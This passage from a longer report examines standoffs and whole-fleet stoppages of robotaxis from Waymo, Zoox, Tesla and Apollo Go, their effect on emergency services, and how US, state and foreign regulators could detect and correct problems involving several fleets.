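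A Level 4 operator can adjust its cars' behavior city by city and check whether people cut in closer a year after the service opens than in the first month. On a single trip, a Level 5 car could meet both drivers who had never seen a driverless car and drivers who had spent years learning how to get past one. Without a marker lamp, a privately owned Level 5 car might also look like any other car. Results from Waymo's highly visible vehicles would then be a poor guide, and the experiments with unrecognizable cars would be more relevant. Those experiments captured only short-term reactions, and Reddy warns that long-term behavior could be very different.

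## Do driverless vehicles block one another and the road?

When a cautious robotaxi meets a human driver on a narrow street, the human can end the standoff by going first. If all the cars are driverless, someone has to resolve it remotely or wait for the software to try something else. In October 2026, pedestrians in Austin filmed a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla Cybercab facing one another on a street with parked cars along both sides.

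Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, posted a video on 26 October of a standoff between a Waymo, a Zoox and a Cybercab, and mentioned earlier "duels" between two robotaxis without giving details. The Chinese technology site 快科技 gives a fuller account in *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), based on a description from the person filming. The Waymo met the Zoox head-on and kept edging forward. The Cybercab tried to reverse to make room, but went back and forth several times without ending the standoff. Neither account quotes any of the three companies or reports how long the standoff lasted or how it ended.

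The evidence is one bystander's video, shot from the sidewalk. 快科技 attributes the problem to software that cannot negotiate with other companies' software. That is plausible, but the video cannot show whether one of the cars was waiting for a remote assistant or could not reverse because it had detected something behind it.

The cars also kept moving, so this was a livelock rather than a deadlock. In a livelock, each party keeps reacting to the others and none makes progress. This is harder to monitor. CoSafe looks for deadlocks among vehicles that have stood still. California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services, counts a "stoppage event" when a car stops for at least 120 seconds and cannot proceed without outside help, according to a filing by Waymo (2026). Both methods might miss a car that rolls forward a little every minute.

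A second encounter followed in Austin about a week later. A Cybercab passenger posted photographs of one Waymo stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab and another close behind the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that the passenger said the first Waymo had turned right into the wrong lane. If so, this was an ordinary driving error, and a human driver in the Cybercab's place would have been just as stuck.

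### Cars of the same make

Cars that run the same software get stuck too. On 6 December 2025, three Waymos ended up nose to nose on a narrow residential street in San Francisco. Two had apparently touched, and the third drove up and stopped. Neighbors could not get out of their driveways, apparently until a Waymo employee arrived (Hoodline's *Robotaxi Showdown Traps Drivers on Quiet San Francisco Block* (2025)). The two minor sideswipes in 2023 were also between cars of the same make, Cruise.

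Identical software can cause a standoff. Two cars running the same program in mirror-image positions tend to make the same choice, so if one waits, both wait. The developer can add a tie-breaker, such as letting the car with the lower serial number go first, but competing developers would have to agree on one.

These few cases cannot show whether driverless cars of different makes are more likely to get stuck when they meet than cars of the same make. A Waymo in San Francisco meets other Waymos far more often than it meets a rival's driverless car. Even if meetings between different makes were ten times as likely to go wrong, most incidents there could still involve only Waymos.

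Sometimes many cars repeat one car's choice. In November 2026, a driver in San Francisco filmed 23 Waymos lined up behind a van that had apparently stopped in their lane. *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* (Herger, 2026) reports that they would have had to cross a double solid line to pass it. If each of 23 human drivers independently had a 20% chance of going around, the chance that all 23 would stay put would be 0.8²³, or about 0.6%. With the same 20% chance, 23 cars whose shared software made them all decide alike would all stay put 80% of the time. The first Waymo may have been right to wait, since crossing the line is also risky, but its developer probably assessed that decision for one car rather than for a queue of 23.

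### When a stop moves the risk to other people

Stopping is the usual minimal risk condition because a stopped car can no longer run into anything. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach assumes surrounding traffic can adapt to a stationary vehicle. Traffic on a quiet street usually can, but on a fast road the drivers behind must notice the car in time, and on a narrow street the car may block a fire engine's only way through.

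The survey lists 11 publicly reported incidents. In San Francisco's North Beach in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time, close together in travel lanes on narrow streets, and could not clear the road. In Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over during severe weather and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. Each car had responded to the weather as its developer intended, but stopped in a bad place.

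Tandon and colleagues' list also includes an incident in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit them, so a rule that a car must always clear the lane would be dangerous too. They want cars that can understand gestures and spoken instructions, and remote staff who can guide the cars to a better spot. The list shows what can go wrong but not how often, because the incidents come from news reports and hearings, and a few involve no stop at all.

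How long a car stays put matters a great deal. Suppose 600 cars an hour use a lane that can release 1,800 an hour once it is clear. If a stopped car blocks the lane for *T* hours, the total delay to everyone behind it is

½ × 600 × T² × 1,800 / (1,800 − 600)

A two-minute stop delays other people by half an hour in total, and a 20-minute stop delays them by 50 hours. Some drivers would turn off before joining the queue, but the total delay still grows much faster than the length of the stop.

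### The ambulance in Austin

Early on 1 March 2026, a gunman killed three people and injured 15 others on West Sixth Street in Austin. The first emergency call came at 1:58 a.m. According to The Austin Chronicle, a Waymo stopped in the middle of Nueces Street about eight minutes later, in front of an ambulance that then had to take another route. Waymo confirmed that the car was on its way to pick up a rider (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*), and says the car had begun a U-turn to get out of the way.

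According to Axios, a police officer scanned a code on the side of the car to reach Waymo's staff and then drove the car into a parking garage. The Texas Tribune reports that the officer did this within a minute and a half of arriving.

The city's emergency chiefs do not think the car significantly slowed the response. Robert Luckritz, who heads the ambulance service, said in CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* that crews arrived within 57 seconds and that he did not believe the blockage had affected any patient. The chiefs can judge this better than people who saw the video. But 57 seconds is how long the first crews took to arrive, and it does not show how much time the blocked ambulance lost.

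The video also doesn't show a second blockage. Minutes later, firefighters who had set up a corridor for ambulances found four or five Waymos queued at Sixth and Guadalupe, with ambulances backing up behind them. Firefighters and police officers waved the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light, but the cars moved only after someone contacted Waymo's remote assistance. The Austin Chronicle reports the officials' reassurance about Nueces Street but gives no estimate of the time lost at Guadalupe. An ambulance commander told the city council that Waymo had been expected to keep its cars about 1,000 feet from the scene but had set up a much smaller zone.

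Stationary cars can also obstruct firefighters at the scene. A fire official said at the same meeting that in October 2025 a Waymo in Austin backed over a fire hose and got stuck there once the hose filled with water.

### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, including 130,000 homes and businesses. Some Waymos stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them, according to Fortune (2025).

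Waymo designed its cars' software to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day (Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025)). But at some signals, a car first asked a remote assistant to confirm that it could go, and waited for the answer. Waymo had adopted this precaution when its fleet was smaller. From about 5 p.m., requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55.

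An invented example shows how abruptly such a system can fail. Suppose 400 cars share a team of assistants who can answer 40 requests a minute. If each car needs help every 20 minutes, the team receives 20 requests a minute and can answer almost at once. In a power cut, each car needs help after every four minutes of driving, which would mean 100 requests a minute if no car had to wait. The queue grows until the waiting cars reduce new requests to 40 a minute. That happens when the average wait is six minutes, because 400 / (4 + 6) = 40. Each car then spends six of every ten minutes waiting, so a fivefold rise in the need for help leaves 240 of the 400 cars standing still at any moment, up from almost none.

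In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car stuck behind another can't use permission to go until the car in front moves, so the order in which a team answers the cars matters. A team that treats each car as independent may waste many of its answers.

Waymo told the Commission that 829 of its cars had driven in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and after over 96% of these stops the car drove on by itself. Staff or first responders had to retrieve the car in the remaining cases, including some where it had parked out of the way. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis in its summary of a later hearing, but apparently mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

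Some of those stops obstructed no one, since the total includes ordinary congestion. However, the 96% would include a car that sat in an intersection for half an hour and then drove on. The length of the stops would be a much better measure of the harm than their number, but Waymo declined to disclose it at the hearing.

The city's own records appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). They contain 42 separate incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the 42 involved more than one driverless car. The effects on public services included:

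- A disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way to a call and delayed it by 40 minutes.
- Another fully blocked Grant Avenue, and with it a fire crew on its way to a working fire.
- Firefighters at the burning substation had to move a Waymo before more crews could get in.
- Stationary Waymos blocked city transit vehicles in seven incidents, one of them for 41 minutes.

Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. Waymo had staffed both the hotline and its remote assistance team for cars that need help one at a time, so both were overloaded. The city considers its figures an undercount, because its staff were busy with the emergency. It also admits it cannot always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

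Waymo has since set up alerts for a sudden rise in such requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they ask less often. This should help in the next power cut but may do little in a different emergency, such as an earthquake that also cuts the phone network. On 4 July 2026, some of Waymo's cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). Hoodline's *Robotaxis Stall in Austin Floodwaters as Cops, Feds and Lawmakers Pile On* (2026) reports that several Waymo cars in Austin drove into the same flooded stretch of road and stopped there.

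### The stoppage in Wuhan

In the closest Chinese case, cars belonging to Apollo Go, Baidu's robotaxi service, started to stop on main roads and elevated expressways in Wuhan at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026. Some stood in fast lanes with their hazard lights flashing (TechNode, *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays*, 2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters (2026), and the police blamed a system malfunction without elaborating.

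A commentary published a hundred days later, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), gives a more specific cause. It says 80 to 100 cars lost contact with the company's servers, which triggered their minimal risk response of stopping where they were. It also says several drivers hit stopped cars from behind. The police reported no injuries. Apollo Go had still not published a detailed explanation by September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), so the lost connection is likely but unconfirmed.

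If the commentary is right, the cars were designed to stop when they lost their connection. This is a sensible precaution for a single car, which may have a fault of its own, but it is dangerous for a fleet. When the servers fail, every car loses its connection at once and stops where it is, even on an elevated road with no shoulder. A car that could drive to the next exit without a connection would have avoided most of the danger. A draft Chinese standard would require the onboard system to handle communication failures.

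The company's support failed much as Waymo's did. One passenger needed more than 20 calls to reach customer service (凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026)), and another spent almost two hours on an elevated road before traffic police helped. Apollo Go suspended its service in the city the next day. Cars returned to some outlying districts in August, after China resumed authorizing robotaxis in July (San Vicente (2026), in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents*).

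### One make or several

Having several makes on the road gives some protection against this kind of failure, because a fault in one company's software or servers leaves the others running. But each added make also drives in ways that the other makes' developers have not tested against. The table illustrates both effects, assuming that a city has 1,000 robotaxis split equally between makes and that a storm has a 10% chance of stopping all the cars of any one make, independently of the rest.

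| | One make | Two makes | Four makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one fleet stops | 10% | 19% | 34% |
| Cars stopped when one fleet fails | 1,000 | 500 | 250 |
| Chance that all 1,000 cars stop | 10% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Share of meetings between robotaxis that involve two makes | 0% | 50% | 75% |

The average number of stopped cars is 100 in every column, but with more makes of car the stoppages are smaller and more frequent. A city would probably prefer that, because a few hundred stopped cars leave more routes open for ambulances than a thousand do. The advantage is smaller if each company's crews retrieve only its own cars, because a company with a quarter of the cars and a quarter of the crews takes as long to clear them as a single company with all the cars and crews would.

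The assumption of independence is also optimistic, because all the makes in a city may use the same phone networks and power grid. A network failure could simultaneously stop several fleets that rely on remote help.

Simulations give different results on how much harm comes from mixing driving systems. In the CoSafe study, without the roadside unit, three different systems driving together crashed and deadlocked about as often as the average for seven systems that each drove only with copies of itself. Mixing did no obvious extra harm, but four of the seven systems were not in the mix, and crashes were so frequent that they could easily have hidden the effect of a mismatch. By contrast, most of the workable yielding rules in Li and colleagues' warehouse simulation failed when mixed, though the warehouse had no human drivers to break a jam. Neither study used any commercial fleet's software.

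The share of driverless cars matters as well. The delays in Reddy's traffic simulation came from human drivers' reactions to automated cars, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how often driverless cars would meet each other. If they make up a share *s* of well-mixed traffic, about *s*² of all meetings involve two of them. That is one meeting in 2,500 when *s* is 2%, and about one in six when it is 40%. A twentyfold increase in their share would produce about 400 times as many meetings between them, so the small number of standoffs so far is not very reassuring.

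On present evidence, whole-fleet stoppages are a more serious problem than standoffs between makes. The standoff between three makes blocked one street, while the stoppages in San Francisco and Wuhan affected large parts of each city. A city would therefore do better today with several makes than with one. Standoffs could become the more serious problem as the fleets grow, unless the companies find a way to settle which vehicle goes first.

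### Injuries, delays and nuisances

Few of these incidents injured anyone, with the clear exception of the pedestrian whom a robotaxi dragged. Police reported no injuries in Wuhan, although cars stopped in fast lanes could easily have caused some. The accounts of the standoffs don't mention any injuries either. The Texas Tribune reports that Travis County, which includes most of Austin, had 15,872 crashes in 2024, and that the city's records for that year include two crashes involving a self-driving car.

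Delays are better documented, and the worst affected emergency services. San Francisco's filing does not report that the 40-minute ambulance delay harmed a patient. But such a delay could kill a patient, and a comparison of crash rates would not include that death because the robotaxi hit nobody.

Most of the rest is nuisance, such as the blocked driveways in San Francisco. One driver said she waited 50 minutes behind two Waymos at a traffic light before calling the police, according to Motor1's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move*. Her account may be accurate, but one complaint is little evidence of how often this happens.

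Waymo, San Francisco and Austin have published no count of encounters between driverless vehicles of different makes. Federal crash reports need not include standoffs that don't lead to a crash, and Austin's list includes only incidents that someone reports.

The whole-fleet stoppages apply more directly to Level 5 than the standoffs do, because cars that share software or servers with a large fleet can all fail together. A human driver can get through a power cut by treating dark signals as four-way stops, so a Level 5 car would have to do the same, even if nobody answered its request for confirmation. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, where a human would not, is arguably Level 3 rather than Level 4. By that reasoning, it would be even further from Level 5.

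A Level 4 operator can order its cars back to a depot, but this takes time. In San Francisco, reports of incidents peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars owned by families might have no depot to return to and no retrieval crews nearby. A faulty update could also stop cars of one make across a whole region, rather than one city, on the same evening.

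## Who can see and correct problems that involve several fleets?

Suppose a Waymo and a Zoox meet head-on in a narrow Austin street, like two of the three cars in the October standoff, and neither can get past for 20 minutes. Nobody is hurt and the cars don't touch. To prevent a repeat, someone has to learn of the standoff, compare the two companies' records and get at least one company to change its software. In the United States this process may never start, because neither company has to tell a federal regulator about the standoff.

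### The records of one standoff

Each company would probably have a good recording from its own car. Automated vehicles carry many sensors and tend to have advanced recording equipment, so companies can generally describe a crash in detail, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). Waymo's recording would show where the Zoox was, what Waymo's software predicted the Zoox would do, and when the Waymo requested help from a remote assistant. But each company would know only what its own car was waiting for.

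An engineer with both cars' recordings might soon see that each had been waiting for the other to back up. Diagnosing such problems may get harder as developers adopt end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does everything from perception to decisions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan warned UN experts in October 2026 that it can be difficult to reproduce such a system's behavior or find the root cause of an accident.

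NHTSA can require companies to answer specific questions and may investigate incidents without a collision, so it could ask both companies for their recordings. But it would first have to hear about the standoff from a complaint, a news story or a video like the one in October. The City of Austin might hear sooner if somebody reported it to the city's public log, but city officials are still asking for better access to company data, according to The Austin Chronicle.

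| Step | Who could take it | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the standoff | The companies, bystanders, the city | The companies need not report it |
| Obtain both recordings | NHTSA, perhaps the state | Someone has to draw their attention to it |
| Find the mismatch | Whoever has both recordings | Nobody compares them routinely |
| Require a change | NHTSA or the state | Each company can blame the other |

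### What companies must report to NHTSA

The federal duty to report comes from NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025. It covers only crashes, meaning physical impacts that cause, or allegedly cause, damage or injury. A company has five days to report a crash if someone dies or goes to a hospital, an airbag goes off, a vehicle needs a tow, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. It must report a less serious crash the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, the company must report the crash only if its own vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

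Applied to the narrow street, the rules work as follows.

| What happens | Federal report |
|---|---|
| The cars face each other for 20 minutes without touching | None |
| An ambulance waits behind them for 40 minutes | None |
| The Zoox rolls into the stationary Waymo and does $400 of damage | Monthly, from Zoox only |
| The same impact does $4,000 of damage | Monthly, from one company, and from the other if it has materially different information |
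| The same impact leaves one car needing a tow | The same, but within five days |
| A human driver swerves around them and does $4,000 of damage to a parked car | Monthly, if a robotaxi contributed or someone alleges that it did |

Before June 2025, Waymo would have had to report the $400 impact too. Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* gives a similar example of a crash that no longer has to be reported. NHTSA stopped requiring these reports because they seldom led to any follow-up, which is reasonable when a careless human driver bumps a parked robotaxi. But a driverless car can also help cause a minor collision by stopping where another car's software predicts it will keep moving. NHTSA accepts that a stationary automated car can contribute to a crash, and relies on reports of the more severe ones.

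NHTSA also stopped requiring more than one company to report the same crash unless their information differs materially. This removed many duplicates, since General Motors and Cruise used to file separate reports on every Cruise crash. But in a crash between two makes, the second report is valuable because it comes from the other car's sensors. The two companies' information should nearly always differ, so both should report, but the companies themselves decide whether the difference is material.

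In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA declined to require companies to report near misses because of the extra burden on them. It left the order unchanged but plans to make it a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to ask for changes.

California comes closer to covering a standoff. Its definition of a stoppage event would include one that lasted two minutes and needed outside help to end. Under the UN's draft guidance, a manufacturer might have to report a standoff as a failure to meet the driving requirements. In both systems each company reports on its own car, so an official would still have to notice that two entries described the same event.

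### Missing mileage, duplicates and redactions

Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found several gaps in the federal data when they compared Waymo's crashes with those of human drivers. In April 2026, IIHS asked NHTSA to require every fleet to report its monthly mileage by location (IIHS, 2026). NHTSA declined to collect mileage under the order, which it describes as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. It can ask for mileage when it investigates.

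That may be enough for finding a faulty part, but it is poor for finding a mismatch between fleets. In well-mixed traffic, the number of meetings between two fleets grows with the product of their mileages. If one fleet doubles its miles in a city and the other triples its miles, they meet about six times as often. If crashes between them then rose from five to 20, the crash rate per meeting would have fallen by a third, but without mileage data the problem would seem to have become four times as bad.

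Linking the reports on one crash is also difficult. Teoh and colleagues point out that the database assigns incident numbers by company rather than by crash, so a Waymo report and a Zoox report on the same collision may have different numbers. NHTSA encourages companies to include the other report's number in their written description. But that description is one of three fields that companies may claim are confidential, along with the software version and whether the car was inside its operational design domain (ODD).

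Nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read contained redactions, and companies had blacked out some entirely. IIHS saw no reason to omit road names, which other crash databases include. NHTSA holds the full versions but says federal law forbids it to give the confidential parts to state governments. A state official who can suspend a company may therefore know less about a crash than NHTSA does, unless the state demands the details itself.

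The database also has a single category for remote staff, whether they steer the car or only advise it. All 112 of Cruise's driverless incidents list a remote operator or assistant in that field, while none of Waymo's 372 do, although Waymo is known to use remote assistance. In a standoff, an investigator needs to know whether the software or a remote human made the car wait.

A Tesla with a safety monitor on board may leave even less of a record when it gets stuck. The Next Web reports that the monitors' interventions fall outside the framework that covers Waymo's driverless service. A Tesla could therefore get stuck as often as a Waymo but appear to do so less often.

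### The warning of July 2026

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) told developers of driverless vehicles that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency" and did not accept that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

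Many such incidents involve no collision, so NHTSA probably learned of them from sources other than its crash reports. It can evidently act on blockages that nobody has to report, but its letter came four months after the Austin shooting and more than six months after the San Francisco power cut.

NHTSA sent the letter to the whole industry, though Axios considered Waymo the real target in *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). NHTSA told the companies to start fixing the problem immediately and promised to schedule meetings by the end of July to hear their solutions. The Next Web wrongly reported that the companies had missed a deadline to fix the problem by then.

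NHTSA also has stronger tools, such as formal investigations and recalls. Its work with companies on crash reports contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The reports cover driver-assistance systems as well as automated driving systems (ADSs), so some of these cases may not involve driverless cars. Waymo's recalls over school buses and construction zones show what the agency can get a single company to do.

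A recall requires a defect in a particular company's product. After the Austin standoff, Waymo could show that its cars get past thousands of human drivers in narrow streets, and Zoox might be able to show the same, which would make it hard to call either car defective. The July letter suggests a way around this problem, because NHTSA expects a driverless car to get out of an ambulance's way, whatever the other vehicles are doing. By that standard, both cars fail if an ambulance is stuck behind them. If the standoff only keeps a few neighbors from their driveways, NHTSA would have more trouble showing an unreasonable risk to safety.

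On 31 July 2026, NHTSA began revising its voluntary guidance on ADSs. It will take comments until 31 July 2027 and release the draft chapter by chapter. GlobalAutoRegs lists 15 possible topics, including emergency responders, remote assistance, work zones and data reporting. None is specifically about how one company's cars should deal with another's, although the chapter on driving competence could cover it. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026), in its account of the federal plans, quotes a call for mandatory safety management systems and "national data-sharing initiatives".

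Binding rules may follow. According to Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026), NHTSA announced in March that it would develop performance requirements for ADSs, and the federal agenda released in July lists an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on performance assessments. An agency uses such a notice to request comments before it drafts a rule.

### Who can order a change

Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles since 2017. Under state rules that took effect at the end of May 2026, a company needs authorization from the Department of Motor Vehicles before its cars can carry passengers. The company must certify that its cars can obey traffic law and supply a plan for emergency crews, The Texas Tribune reports. The department can investigate a company and suspend or revoke its authorization. If Waymo and Zoox cars blocked a street in a standoff, the department could threaten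 either company with suspension, but it would need a reason to choose one, and suspending both would be out of proportion to the problem.

Local officials in Austin mostly have to persuade driverless car companies to fix problems. The school district's police gave Waymo 25 tickets for passing stopped school buses. Travis Pickford, an assistant chief, told the Tribune that Waymo paid every ticket on time but its cars kept committing the violation, whereas human drivers tend not to reoffend. The district also asked Waymo to stop driving during pickup and drop-off hours, and the company refused. A fine large enough to change one person's behavior is presumably too small to matter to a company with thousands of cars.

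California can restrict driverless cars more narrowly, as when it barred Waymo's only from freeways in November. Operators there must also report incidents and mileage to state regulators, according to Virginia's transportation department. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, still wants stricter statewide rules.

London may soon have driverless cars from several companies. The Next Web reports that Uber and Wayve have approval for supervised rides there and that Waymo planned to open by the end of 2026. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for government inspectors who investigate incidents to reduce risk rather than to assign blame. That approach would suit a standoff between two companies' cars in which neither company did anything clearly wrong. A national pause in authorizations, like the one China ended in July 2026, can cover several fleets at once, but it may also hold back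 companies whose cars had no part in the problem.

The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a bill in the US Congress, would set national safety standards and require more data from companies, but parts of it could limit what states and cities may regulate, according to The Austin Chronicle. In late July, Representative Kevin Mullin introduced a bill that would require NHTSA to set minimum standards for how driverless cars interact with first responders. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* doubted that members would see a benefit in voting on such a contentious issue before the November elections. A federal law that limited states' power to regulate without requiring NHTSA to examine interactions between fleets would probably make standoffs harder to correct.

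### Remote assistance as oversight

Until a regulator acts, the companies' remote staff are best placed to end a standoff. In October 2026, Britain proposed that the UN's experts distinguish four kinds of remote support. These would have very different effects in the narrow street.

| Kind of support | What the distant human does | Likely effect on the standoff |
|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the ADS until someone lifts the order | Leaves the car standing there |
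| Remote fleet management | Observes the car | None, unless the observer alerts someone |
| Remote assistance | Gives information to an ADS that keeps driving | May get the car to back up |
| Remote driving | Drives the car | Can back the car out if the link is fast and reliable |

Waymo's assistants only advise, and they respond to specific requests from the car (Muller, 2026). A car that keeps edging forward, like the Waymo in October, might not send a request because its software still predicts that it can get through. After the March shooting in Austin, a police officer at the scene had to move the Waymo, although Waymo says the episode lasted under three minutes.

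Some of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines, about 8,500 miles away, and members of Congress have asked whether that is safe. A signal in optical fiber needs at least 0.14 seconds to travel that far and back. This delay would matter if the assistants were steering the cars, but it makes little difference when they are giving advice. When many cars ask for help at once, as in San Francisco's power cut, the wait for a free assistant is far longer than the signal delay. Markey (2026), a US senator who investigated the companies' remote operations, found that they differ in their operators' locations and qualifications and in how much connection delay they allow. He asked NHTSA to open an investigation.

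If two companies' assistants face the same blockage, each sees it through their own car's cameras. Without a direct line to each other, they have much the same problem as the cars. Suppose each assistant tells their car either to back up or to wait, with equal chance, and each attempt takes a minute. Half the time they make the same choice and have to try again, so the standoff lasts two minutes on average, and one in 16 standoffs lasts more than four minutes. Real assistants would watch the other car and adapt, so these estimates are probably too pessimistic, but the assistants could settle the matter on the first attempt if they could phone each other.

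A police officer dealing with a standoff between driverless cars from three companies might have to call all three. During the power cut, San Francisco's dispatchers spent an average of about five minutes on each call to Waymo's hotline. At that rate, three calls in a row would take about 15 minutes. A shared hotline would help, as would an agreement that any one company's staff can decide on behalf of the others which car backs up first.

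Britain also suggested that the UN experts consider new requirements for what an automated driving system must do when expected remote support does not arrive. If the phone network failed, such a requirement would be more useful than remote assistants who respond faster.

### Shared records of blockages

The simplest reform would be to give each crash a single ID number, whichever companies report it. NHTSA could do this when it turns its crash-reporting order into a regulation. A more ambitious reform would have every fleet log the blockages that stop its cars, including those that involve no contact.

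NHTSA's objection about cost has some merit. The agency estimates that each crash report takes two hours of staff time. At that rate, reports on the 1,593 long stops by Waymo's cars during the power cut would have taken about 3,200 hours, a sixth of the time NHTSA expects the whole industry to spend on reporting in a year. But the cars already record when and where they stop. A company could automatically export the time, place and length of each stop, the kind of vehicle in the way and what ended the blockage, and write a full report only when a regulator asked.

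The time and place of a stop reveal little about how the software works, and NHTSA already treats most of a crash report as public, though companies may object that the logs would reveal trade secrets. The recordings are more sensitive, but a regulator could view both companies' recordings of one scene without showing either company the other's. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objects to judging one company by what assessors learn from another, but that objection is weaker here because the regulator would be examining an event that involved both.

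Companies would also find it harder to leave incidents out of shared logs. If Zoox recorded a 20-minute standoff with a Waymo and Waymo recorded nothing at that time and place, the omission would be obvious. When a car gets stuck alone, there is no second company's log to compare.

NHTSA wants to avoid a patchwork of state reporting rules, and separate logs for Texas and California would duplicate work. But VDOT warns that more states may start their own programs if federal reporting shrinks. A federal log that states could read in full would better address both concerns.

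### Common tests between makes

A regulator could also require new makes to pass common tests before they share a street. American safety standards must be practicable and objective, and a manufacturer must be able to ensure that its vehicle complies. A test against a rival's current software would not meet the last condition, because the rival could change its software the following month.

Reference cars with fixed, published behavior would work better, as in the braking test that Li and colleagues proposed. For narrow streets, a regulator might use one car that edges forward, one that waits and one that backs up, and require each new make to get past all three within a minute. Developers would not have to hand over any code, and they could rehearse the test in simulation.

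Two makes of car that both passed the tests might still get stuck when they meet, and developers might tune their cars to the reference cars rather than to real traffic. Regulators could reduce both problems by adding scenes from the shared logs to the tests each year, but the logs would have to exist first.

### An authority for the whole street

An official body would have to read the logs, compare the recordings and act on what it found. Today NHTSA looks for defects in products, states authorize companies, and the National Transportation Safety Board, which has examined some of Waymo's failures, can only recommend changes. A traffic-level safety authority would be responsible for how the fleets behave together, and could set temporary conditions for all of them, such as a rule on which vehicle backs up in a narrow street.

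A new agency would be expensive and would overlap with all three of these bodies. Few standoffs between makes are publicly known, and 快科技 describes Austin as the only city in the world where Waymo, Zoox and Tesla all run driverless taxis. A small unit inside NHTSA or a state's motor vehicle department seems more proportionate for now, provided it can get recordings from every company. Its most useful early task might be to send every fleet the same road-closure notice, so that cities don't have to rely on each company to set its own exclusion zone. Austin relied on companies to do this in March.

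Some vehicles without a steering wheel need an exemption from federal standards written for human drivers. NHTSA now grants these exemptions with operating terms that it can revise quickly as the technology changes or safety issues arise. It could use those terms to require cooperation between fleets. But a car with ordinary controls that meets the standards needs no exemption, so the terms might apply to only one of the two cars in a standoff.

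Most of these arrangements assume that a few large companies run their own cars. NHTSA's order covers Level 5 as well as Level 4 and applies to 106 named companies, but it imposes no duties on individual owners. If a family's Level 5 car got stuck in a narrow street, there might be no operator watching it, and the Texas authorization, which applies to commercial operations, might not cover it. Responsibility could also be harder to trace if one supplier sold the same ADS to several carmakers. In a paper on approving an ADS separately from the vehicle, Britain warned of withheld information and unclear legal responsibility. An automatic log in every car would work for private owners too, but it would record where families drive, which a robotaxi company's log of its own fleet mostly does not.
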